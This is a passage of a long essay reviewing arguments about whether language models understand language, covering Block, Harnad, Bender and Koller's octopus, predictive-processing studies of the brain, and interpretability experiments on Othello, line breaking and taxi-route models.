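Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He accepts that the process may differ from a human one, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds work differently. He objects to tests based only on answers. The machine would pass Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test of understanding, for example, if its programmers knew the subject well enough.

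Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

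That answer works against a definition, but size matters a great deal for actual language models. A model with a trillion parameters has only one parameter for every thousand of Block's meaningful sentences. It could not store a separate reply to each sentence, let alone to each conversation, so it must produce most of its replies by a method that needs less storage. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such combinatorial explosions. Block answers that anyone who adds this requirement to the definition has conceded his point, since it is a condition on the inner process. He also suspects that human brains only postpone the explosion.

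A method that uses few resources may still be crude. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. A sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block suggests that a modest table combined with a set of such tricks might converse as well as most people do. Sceptics who think that language models mix memorised text with shortcuts are proposing something similar, and only evidence about the models' inner workings can settle whether they are right. Block does not rule out intelligent machines. He says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own.

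### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more characters they can't read. Harnad thinks this would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers do something like it with the help of their first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language.

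His proposed solution starts with the senses. A system stores copies of what its sensors receive from horses, learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. After learning "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees. Harnad holds that the rest of the vocabulary could inherit its grounding through such descriptions.

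*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out two differences between Harnad's problem and Searle's argument. Harnad's problem concerns only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks, and Harnad thinks his problem can be solved. He proposed neural networks as the part of a system that would learn to recognise horses. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text receives the word "horse" without any contact with horses, so the same worry arises about the vectors, or lists of numbers, inside it. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) rejects Harnad's problem as ill-posed because it rests on its opponents' assumption that minds are built from symbol systems.

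The zebra example also supports the opposing view, because people learn most technical vocabulary through descriptions. A bending moment, for example, is not something anyone can see. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. Indirect grounding seems to need some directly grounded words to start from, which is a difficulty for a text-only model.

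Unlike Searle, Harnad uses behaviour to judge whether a system's symbols are grounded. His test requires the symbols to meet a formal condition and the system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. He says passing would not prove that the system experiences meaning, but would be as close to proof as anyone can hope to get.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

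In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting how one of them, B, will reply to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends a compliment that B often used. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help.

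This argument leads to predictions about what language models cannot do. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". It failed to complete the sum, and they argued that the task was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference that July. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues, reports that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition and about 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included worked examples. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorised answers cannot explain that score. Accuracy fell to about a quarter with four digits, so GPT-3 had not mastered addition.

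Bender and Koller could reply that arithmetic is a special case. It consists of relations between numbers, and written sums reproduce those relations, whereas a coconut is a physical object that text can only describe. That seems right, and it makes their argument more plausible for physical subjects than for formal ones. But the octopus has overheard only two people, while language models train on the writings of many who have built catapults or encountered bears. How much a model can learn about the physical world from such text is an empirical question.

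Bender and Koller also limit their claim to training on text alone. They argue that nobody should expect a model trained on the text of a vast number of Java programs, but on no data from running them, to work out what a program will output. The argument applies much less directly to a model whose reinforcement learning included running its own code.

### What "stochastic parrot" means

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is shorthand for the view that models choose words by statistics without regard to their meaning. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the paper concerns the energy used in training, large collections of undocumented text and the prejudices in them, and readers who mistake fluent output for a person's considered view.

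*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that people now apply the phrase to models very different from those of 2021. At least five claims go by this name:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine passages they have memorised | Correct answers to problems unlike those in the training text |
| Word statistics and other surface patterns explain everything models do | Internal states that represent what a text is about and affect the output |
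| Models' words do not refer to anything | A good theory of reference on which they do |
| Models do not intend to communicate anything | Evidence of stable goals behind what they write, plus some agreement on what an intention is |
| Models produce text without regard to its truth | Output that follows the facts even where the training text is mostly wrong |

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* calls the claim about surface patterns the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, and argues against it using tasks that resemble invented languages. Some of the five claims could be true and others false. GPT-3's additions are evidence against mere memorisation, but they don't show that its words refer to anything or that it means to communicate. Sceptics sometimes claim that models only repeat their training text, then reply that a model has no intentions when they are shown a new problem it has solved.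 The reply may be true, but it doesn't support the claim that models only repeat their training text.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models that write out their working before they answer are not mere parrots, because they gain information from their own output. But it finds that the description still fits their lack of any tie to truth. It also warns that thinking of models as parrots might weaken the demand for regulating them, much as happens in step 4 of the next-word argument.

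### Can words get their meaning from text?

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that meaning is not mainly a matter of referring to things. This fits many engineering terms. No beam is perfectly rigid, but engineers know what a perfectly rigid beam is because they know that it would not bend under any load and that a stiff real beam comes close. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings in this sense.

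*Language Models Model Language* (2025) is more radical. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, it defines a language as the totality of its texts, and it regards the demand for grounded meaning as a product of particular theories. On this view, language models are imperfect because they model only language. Someone who doubts that AI can understand engineering could agree with that last point, since engineering also requires that what is built, such as a bridge, holds up.

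*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) argues that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. It draws on a philosophical tradition that includes Hilary Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the two apart. Similarly, the word "coconut" in a model's training text has a history that goes back to people who handled coconuts, and the paper argues that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to coconuts. If this is right, it answers the claim that models' words are about nothing, but it is little evidence of competence, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to pick out elm timber.

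Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest case that AI understands language in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They conclude that advanced models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions, but they leave consciousness aside. They argue that mistakes do not disqualify a model, since people make mistakes too. Like Scott Alexander, they object to calling a model "just" a predictor. Block's table is a problem for their argument because it also seems to answer questions. They could reply that behaviour is good evidence of a mind but not a definition of one, so an impossible table does not refute them. But then what researchers find inside the models could overturn the evidence from behaviour.

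Sceptics have good reason to question Cappelen and Dever's starting point. Weizenbaum's keyword program was only about two hundred lines long, yet Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People readily attribute understanding, and an observation such as "it answered my question" may already include that attribution. Bender and Koller made the same point about A and the octopus's compliment.

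The argument from inherited reference also fails to meet Harnad's demand for a system that can pick out the things its words refer to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates his point that text consists of symbols, so adding more text does not ground them. A text-only model might describe a cracked weld perfectly and still be unable to find the crack in a photograph or on a bridge. Conceptual role doesn't supply that ability either. A camera might, but someone would then have to test whether the model can use it.

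Perhaps the most useful sceptical argument for engineering is in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues. It points out that a short exam can show that a person understands something only because people misunderstand in familiar ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme, for example, can usually use it. GPT-4o explained the ABAB scheme correctly, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and correctly judged that it did not. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models tested gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but were much worse at applying them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an exam written for people can still mislead when a model misunderstands in ways that people don't.

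### What the arguments would show about engineering

If Searle is right, step 2 of the next-word argument is true in the sense of "understand" that interests him. But his argument doesn't support step 3. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he says that a system can have human capacities in some area without any understanding, as the adding machine on his desk does. He also has no objection to using computers as research tools. If the room received engineering questions and the rulebook were good enough, the man inside would return the answers of a competent Chinese engineer. So the Chinese room cannot show that language models will be useless for designing weapons.

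Block's machine would be useful too, if someone had already put the right answers in it. A table for a beam described by five quantities, each with 100 possible values, would need 10¹⁰ entries, so a real table for a whole engineering project would be missing almost all of its entries. If language models resembled such tables, they would do well on textbook problems and badly on new designs. Block's example is therefore a good reason to test models on unpublished problems, though he doesn't argue that they resemble tables.

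Harnad's argument would matter most in work that involves recognising physical things, such as a bad weld or a worn bearing. When an engineer measures a beam and gives a model the figures for a calculation, the engineer provides the connection to the world, so the model doesn't need its own.

The octopus argument, by contrast, predicts practical failure, so it could support step 3, but it combines two kinds of failure. The octopus cannot build the catapult and report what happened, and neither can a text-only model, since reporting a trial requires having carried one out. Bender and Koller also say that the octopus cannot give useful advice about sticks and bears, which would be a failure to learn enough from text. Their prediction about sums has already proved wrong. A sceptic who relies on the octopus should now expect models to do worst where the relevant facts were never written down,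 such as how to tell by feel that a machine tool is about to ruin a part, and should give up the argument if models do well there too.

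## Evidence that human brains also predict

People often respond to the claim that a language model is just a predictor by saying that human brains are predictors too. Scott Alexander makes this argument in his essay on levels of optimisation. It draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The philosopher Andy Clark set out the theory for a wide audience in *Whatever Next?* (2013), and the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of its mathematics.

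### How predictive processing works

A distorted recording of speech can be hard to understand until the listener reads what the speaker said. *Predictive processing increases intelligibility of acoustically distorted speech* describes how the theory explains this. Higher areas of the brain send a prediction of the sound to lower areas. The lower areas compare it with the sound that arrives and send back the difference, called the prediction error. The higher areas use this error to update their model of what the speaker is saying. A listener who has read the words starts with a better prediction, so there is less error to correct.

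In its simplest mathematical form, the update is:

new estimate = prediction + k × (input − prediction)

The weight k is between 0 and 1, and is higher the more reliable the input is relative to the prediction. Suppose a driver expects a bridge to be 100 metres ahead, but it looks 140 metres away. If k is 0.5, the new estimate is 120 metres. In fog, k might fall to 0.25, and the estimate would be 110 metres.

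The theory applies this step at several levels at once. According to *A Broken Duet*, a listener in a conversation predicts sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and the errors at each level pass up to the next. Friston adds that acting can also reduce error. For example, someone who reaches for a light switch and touches bare wall can move their hand until they find the switch.

Experiments support parts of this quite well. *Constructing the hierarchy of predictive auditory sequences in the marmoset brain* reports recordings from monkeys that heard sounds with both a short-term and a longer-term pattern. Breaks in the short-term pattern produced responses in the midbrain and sensory areas, and breaks in the longer one did so further forward in the brain. The monkeys' brains also responded when an expected sound failed to come, which is hard to explain without some kind of expectation.

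The mechanism is less certain. *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders* says that it is difficult to specify in detail how the brain would revise its model, and that some experimental findings seem to contradict each other. The theory's broadest claim, that this one process explains perception, action and learning, is also much harder to test than the claim that brains use expectations.

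### Whether listeners predict the next word

Neuroscientists have known since the 1980s that the brain produces an electrical signal, the N400, about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, and that the signal is larger when the word is unexpected. El Periódico Mediterráneo's *El cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial predicen el lenguaje* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg tested this with ordinary speech, recording the brain activity of 29 people as they listened to about 50 minutes of a German science-fiction audiobook. The N400 tended to be smaller for nouns that three language models rated as more probable. This shows only that similar words are unexpected for both people and the models. It doesn't establish the newspaper's headline claim that brains and AI predict language in the same way.

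This result doesn't even show that the listeners predicted anything before they heard the word, because an unexpected word may be harder to fit into the sentence once heard. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, concludes that the N400 reflects both prediction and this later integration.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) first tested how well people predict the next word in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They asked 50 people to read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. The participants were right 28% of the time on average, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. Their most common guess matched GPT-2's for about half of the words.

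The researchers then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls, without asking them to guess words. Brain activity was statistically related to a word's identity as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, the patients' brain activity fitted that guess before the word began and fitted the word they heard afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues took this as direct evidence that brains continuously predict the next word.

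Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, offer a simpler explanation. If someone hears "Holmes", the word before it was quite likely "Sherlock". A statistical program can therefore use "Holmes" to work out what the brain was doing half a second earlier, when it was only hearing "Sherlock". Schönmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything. The supposed signs of prediction appeared there too, including in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used, and the corrections meant to remove the problem failed. The same doubt applies to the result for wrong guesses, because GPT-2 based those guesses on the preceding words, so they carry information about what the patients had just heard.

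Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that brains predict, and other experiments avoid their objection better. *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* used 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. The sentences in each pair led up to the same last word, such as "baby", but almost never shared any other content words. A pattern of brain activity specific to the coming word appeared about 100 milliseconds after the word became clearly predictable. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain this pattern, although the two sentences may still have been about related things.

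There are limits to how specific such predictions get. If people expect "a kite", for instance, the word "an" should surprise them before they reach the noun. A well-known 2005 experiment reported such an effect. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories and confirmed the effect for the nouns but not for the articles. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* describes a brain signal of readiness for a word's meaning that appears only when the context strongly suggests the word. So people certainly respond to how predictable a word is, and they sometimes prepare for a particular one, but it is not established that they do so for every word.

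### How closely language models match the brain

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal activity of 43 neural networks with brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. The networks that predicted the next word best also best matched the brain recordings and people's reading times, as Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-* reports. Skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. The match was worse for long passages than for sentences and short paragraphs, and it also depended on the network's design.

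Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth dispute that inference in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* A network that predicts words well has usually learned a great deal about grammar and meaning, and that knowledge may be what it shares with the brain. Antonello and Huth found that, even within a single model, the internal states that best predicted future words were not the ones that best fitted brain activity. On their account, next-word prediction is a good way to discover useful features of language, and the brain may have found the same features in some other way. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) supports them by concluding that next-word prediction does not fully explain the alignment.

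Another possibility is that brains predict further ahead than models do. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analyzed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They first fitted the scans using GPT-2's internal state at each word. The fit was best in part of the temporal lobe, where the correlation was 0.23, or 60% of the maximum possible given the noise in the scans. Adding information about the words up to eight places ahead, about three seconds of speech, improved the fit by 23% on average. Frontal areas seemed to forecast further ahead than temporal ones, and forecasts of meaning reached further than forecasts of grammar.

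Schönmann and colleagues' objection probably applies here too, because the coming words also carry information about the present ones. Caucheteux and colleagues ran one test that this objection affects less. They trained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and a more abstract representation of the text eight words ahead, and compared it with a version trained to predict only the next word. The fit to brain activity in frontal and parietal areas improved by a little over 2%, so there is evidence for long-range forecasts, but it is much weaker than one would think from the 23%.

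If brains and models predicted in the same way, better models should be better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Researchers usually test this with surprisal, which is −ln of the word's probability, the same quantity as the training loss. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) explains that better models fit reading times better up to a point. But Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the fit gets worse as models grow larger still. The larger models underestimated how long people took to read names. Oh and Schuler suspect this is because large models memorise so much text. If a reader gives an unusual surname a probability of 0.05, but a model that has memorised the passage gives it 0.9, the model will underestimate how much the reader slows down.

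*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports the opposite trend for brain recordings. Both results could be right, because a reading-time study uses only the model's probability for each word, while a brain study uses thousands of numbers from inside the model. A larger model may represent a sentence in more detail and still make predictions that no human reader would.

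Brains and language models also differ in how they remember text. In brain scans of 219 listeners, *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context* found that models fitted brain activity well only when they received at most a few dozen words of context. Adding a running summary of the earlier text, rather than the text itself, improved the fit in brain areas that handle longer stretches of a story. This suggests that people remember the gist and forget most of the words.

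Researchers at Zhejiang University and their colleagues have studied when this compression happens. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025) reports three experiments that measured listeners' magnetic brain activity. The brain responded more strongly to surprising items in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, and recordings from inside the skulls of people listening to English stories confirmed this pattern. In IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, Nai Ding explains that turning a finished phrase into a single unit takes effort, so the brain gives less priority to predicting the next word. Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, suggests in the same article that people are instead just more open about what might follow a completed phrase. The surprisal measure already allows for some of that,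 since the first word of a phrase is usually harder for any predictor to guess, but people may be less certain at that point than the measure implies.

ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt where Zou works, announced the finding with the claim that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiments show clear signs of prediction within phrases and less prediction at the boundaries between them. But they are evidence against the idea that brains give every next word the same importance, as base models do in training.

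Brains and models may also represent the same sentence differently. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports a brain-scanning study in which models organised the meaning of such sentences quite differently from people. Gina Kuperberg, a cognitive scientist at Tufts University, points out in McNeil (2023), in *AI chatbots work by predicting the next word, so do our brains*, that layers of the brain constantly exchange signals in both directions, whereas a transformer's layers have no such feedback. (A model does read back the words it has written, but that is a much narrower channel.)

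### "You are a predictor too"

Whether this research helps the reply depends on what the sceptic means by step 2 of the next-word argument, which says that a next-word predictor does not understand anything. If it means that nothing that predicts words can understand them, one counterexample refutes it. The 50 people who guessed the words of the podcast were predicting the next word and presumably understood the story. The reply therefore succeeds against this version even if predictive processing is wrong.

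A more careful sceptic says that a model *only* predicts, while people do other things as well. Pointing out that brains also predict would answer this only if brains did nothing else, and that is the part of predictive processing with the weakest support. But the sceptic still has to say which of the other things is necessary for understanding and show that models lack it. Feedback between layers is one candidate, but as Ned Block argued with his example of Martians, a mind may work differently from ours and still be intelligent.

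The reply gives no positive reason to think that models understand, since phone keyboards and tide tables also predict without understanding anything. A statistical match with brain activity adds little. Goldstein and colleagues and Schönmann and colleagues both partly fit brain recordings with arbitrary lists of numbers that only distinguished one word from another, and those lists don't understand English. The participants in these studies were also mostly listening to stories, so even a perfect match would be little evidence that a model can find the mistake in a stress calculation.

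### Learning by acting

The best candidate for what language models lack is contact with the world through action. *Generating Meaning* (2024), which Giovanni Pezzulo wrote with Clark, Friston and others, accepts that brains and generative AI both learn to predict. But an animal has to predict the results of its own actions, and each action tests its model of the world. A system that learns passively from text never runs such a test. The paper argues that this contact with the world is essential for genuine understanding. So although Clark and Friston developed the theory behind the reply "you are a predictor too", they would not accept that reply as a defence of language models.

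An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) shows that acting can matter even when the input is almost the same. They put kittens in pairs in a carousel. One walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop, but those that had ridden did neither until they had been free to move about. The experiment tested how kittens coordinate sight with movement, so the result may not apply to other kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge of material strengths.

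For engineering knowledge, the problem with passive learning is that it can confuse causes. Imagine records of 2,000 bridges, in which engineers mostly chose heavy designs for soft ground and light ones for firm ground:

| Ground | Heavy bridges that failed | Light bridges that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Firm | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

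On either kind of ground, a heavy bridge fails half as often as a light one. But if the records omit the type of ground, a passive learner will find that heavy bridges fail more often. That prediction is correct for these bridges, but it would badly mislead an engineer deciding whether to add steel. Someone who could build both types on randomly chosen sites would soon discover that the heavier design is safer.

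However, Pezzulo and colleagues' argument is weaker than it looks when applied to a model trained on a large library, because people write down what happened when they acted. A model that reads a report of a proper experiment on bridges can learn that the heavier design is safer. Most engineers learn this the same way, since few have ever made a bridge collapse. But a passive learner can't choose the next experiment to settle its own uncertainty, and reading doesn't help where nobody has published a relevant experiment.

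Models that run code choose some of their experiments, and during reinforcement learning the results also change their parameters. In ordinary use the parameters usually stay fixed, so a model can use a correction only while it remains in the model's current input or in saved notes. People remember some of what they learn from a mistake without writing it down.

This narrows the gap a great deal for software, because the program the model tests is the product itself. A simulated beam is different, because the simulation can't show that its own figure for the steel's strength is wrong. To correct that error, someone has to load a real beam and give the model the measurement, or connect the model to equipment so it can run the test itself.

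## Evidence from inside the models

Ned Block's lookup table could give the same answers as a competent engineer, so we can't tell the two apart by their answers alone. Looking inside can help, and a language model is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can stop it after any step, read all the numbers in it, change some and let it continue. They usually look for a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which the model uses to produce its output. Finding a representation is often easier than showing that the model uses it.

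### Probing and intervention

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer revises. A probe is a small program that tries to read some quantity off that state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the model's internal state. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. If the probe does much better than one on an untrained network, the model has learned something about the quantity the probe predicts.

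The model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A 100-metre steel bridge lengthens by about a millimetre for each degree of warming, so someone could work out the temperature by measuring the bridge, but the bridge doesn't use that information. A complicated probe may also do part of the calculation itself.

An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it tests whether the model uses the representation. Researchers edit the internal state so that the probe reads a different value. If the output changes to match the new value, and random edits don't have this effect, the model was using the representation. A probe can also find a representation that the model doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes networks trained on the board game Othello, where the deeper networks used their representation of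 the board to choose moves and the shallow ones did not.

### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a line of one player's discs changes colour when it is trapped between two of the opponent's. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next square played. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no description of the board or of discs changing colour.

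The trained network's first-choice move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that begin on the square C5, about a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers tried to read from the internal state whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complicated probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Next, they edited the state until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each missed legal move and each illegal move included as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.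 The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have been repeating games it had memorised.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The model was not tracking black and white but "mine" and "yours", which swap after every move. Linear probes for these were up to 99.6% accurate. Editing the board also became much simpler:

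x′ = x + αd

Here x is the internal state, d is the direction that represents, say, "mine" on a given square, and α sets the strength of the edit. This addition cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong quantity.

Late in the game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed its board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves at that stage, so the model seems to use more than one method at once.

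In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found very similar representations of the board in all of them. So the result doesn't depend on one network's design, although all seven were trained specifically on the game.

### How Claude breaks a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the line-break study that Scott Alexander cites, looked inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It examined how the model predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width, such as old emails. Suppose a line can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, ending in "element with atomic number 13, also called". A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break first. If the atomic number were 50, the word would be "tin",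 which would fit.

The model receives tokens, not letters. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens, infer the line width from earlier lines, work out how much room is left and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Gurnee and colleagues found internal states for each of these, including the planned next word. The model was planning only one word ahead, but it had to work out that element 13 is aluminium before it could tell whether the word would fit.

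The model represents the character count along a twisted curve in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain this shape as a compromise, because a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful. Parts of the model rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two line up near the end of the line.

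The interventions support this account. When the researchers erased the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the state for one count with the average state for another changed where the model broke the line. The mechanism is imprecise, though. Probes for the count were typically off by about five characters, and some character sequences disrupted the counting.

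The neat geometry may also hold only over a limited range of counts. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a spiral to one model's character counts. The R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but 0.18 when the range extended to 300.

The study is good evidence against the claim that word statistics explain everything a language model does. But line length is a property of the text itself, so the model can learn it without any contact with the world. The result doesn't show that Claude has a comparable model of how a beam bends.

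### Taxi routes and the street map

Making legal moves is often weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

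The researchers therefore tested models on longer sequences. They converted taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks through the same streets. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the first model found the shortest path on 97% of new trips.

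But two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a measure of this from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers forced the models to take detours, both did worse, and the shortest-route model failed almost completely. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

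*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later found an accurate map in the random-walk model's internal states after all. In 200 trials, the researchers edited the state to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection, one turn from its destination. The model chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and never when they made no edit. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the turns stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant places.

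Beckmann and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position on the map. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a few hundred dimensions. On long, unusual trips, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can override it. If that intersection has different exits, the model may output a turn onto a street that doesn't exist. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

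The results differ for the shortest-route model. The table below combines figures from both studies. For the last two rows, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Intersections that researchers could read from the internal state at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
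| Turns for which a probe found the correct next intersection | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Trips still legal with 10% of turns replaced | 6% | At least 99% |
| Trips still legal with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 51% |

The random-walk model was also much larger, but size doesn't seem to explain the difference. An equally large model trained on nearly shortest routes did about as badly as the small one trained on such routes, while a small model trained on random walks had nearly as good a map as the large one. The network's design also had some effect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped a great deal on the taxi task, but widening them hardly did.

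Beckmann and colleagues consider the training data the most important factor. Training on random walks shows a model what can follow a wrong turn, which training on shortest routes never does. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed at once. Published engineering reports are more like shortest routes, because they usually present the design that worked and leave out the failed attempts. If the comparison holds, a model trained mainly on such reports might do well on standard designs and poorly after an unusual choice early in a project. Correcting its own faulty programs during reinforcement learning might help the model, but the taxi studies didn't test that.

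### Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

A street map is a list of facts, whereas engineers also rely on general laws. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling stones and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

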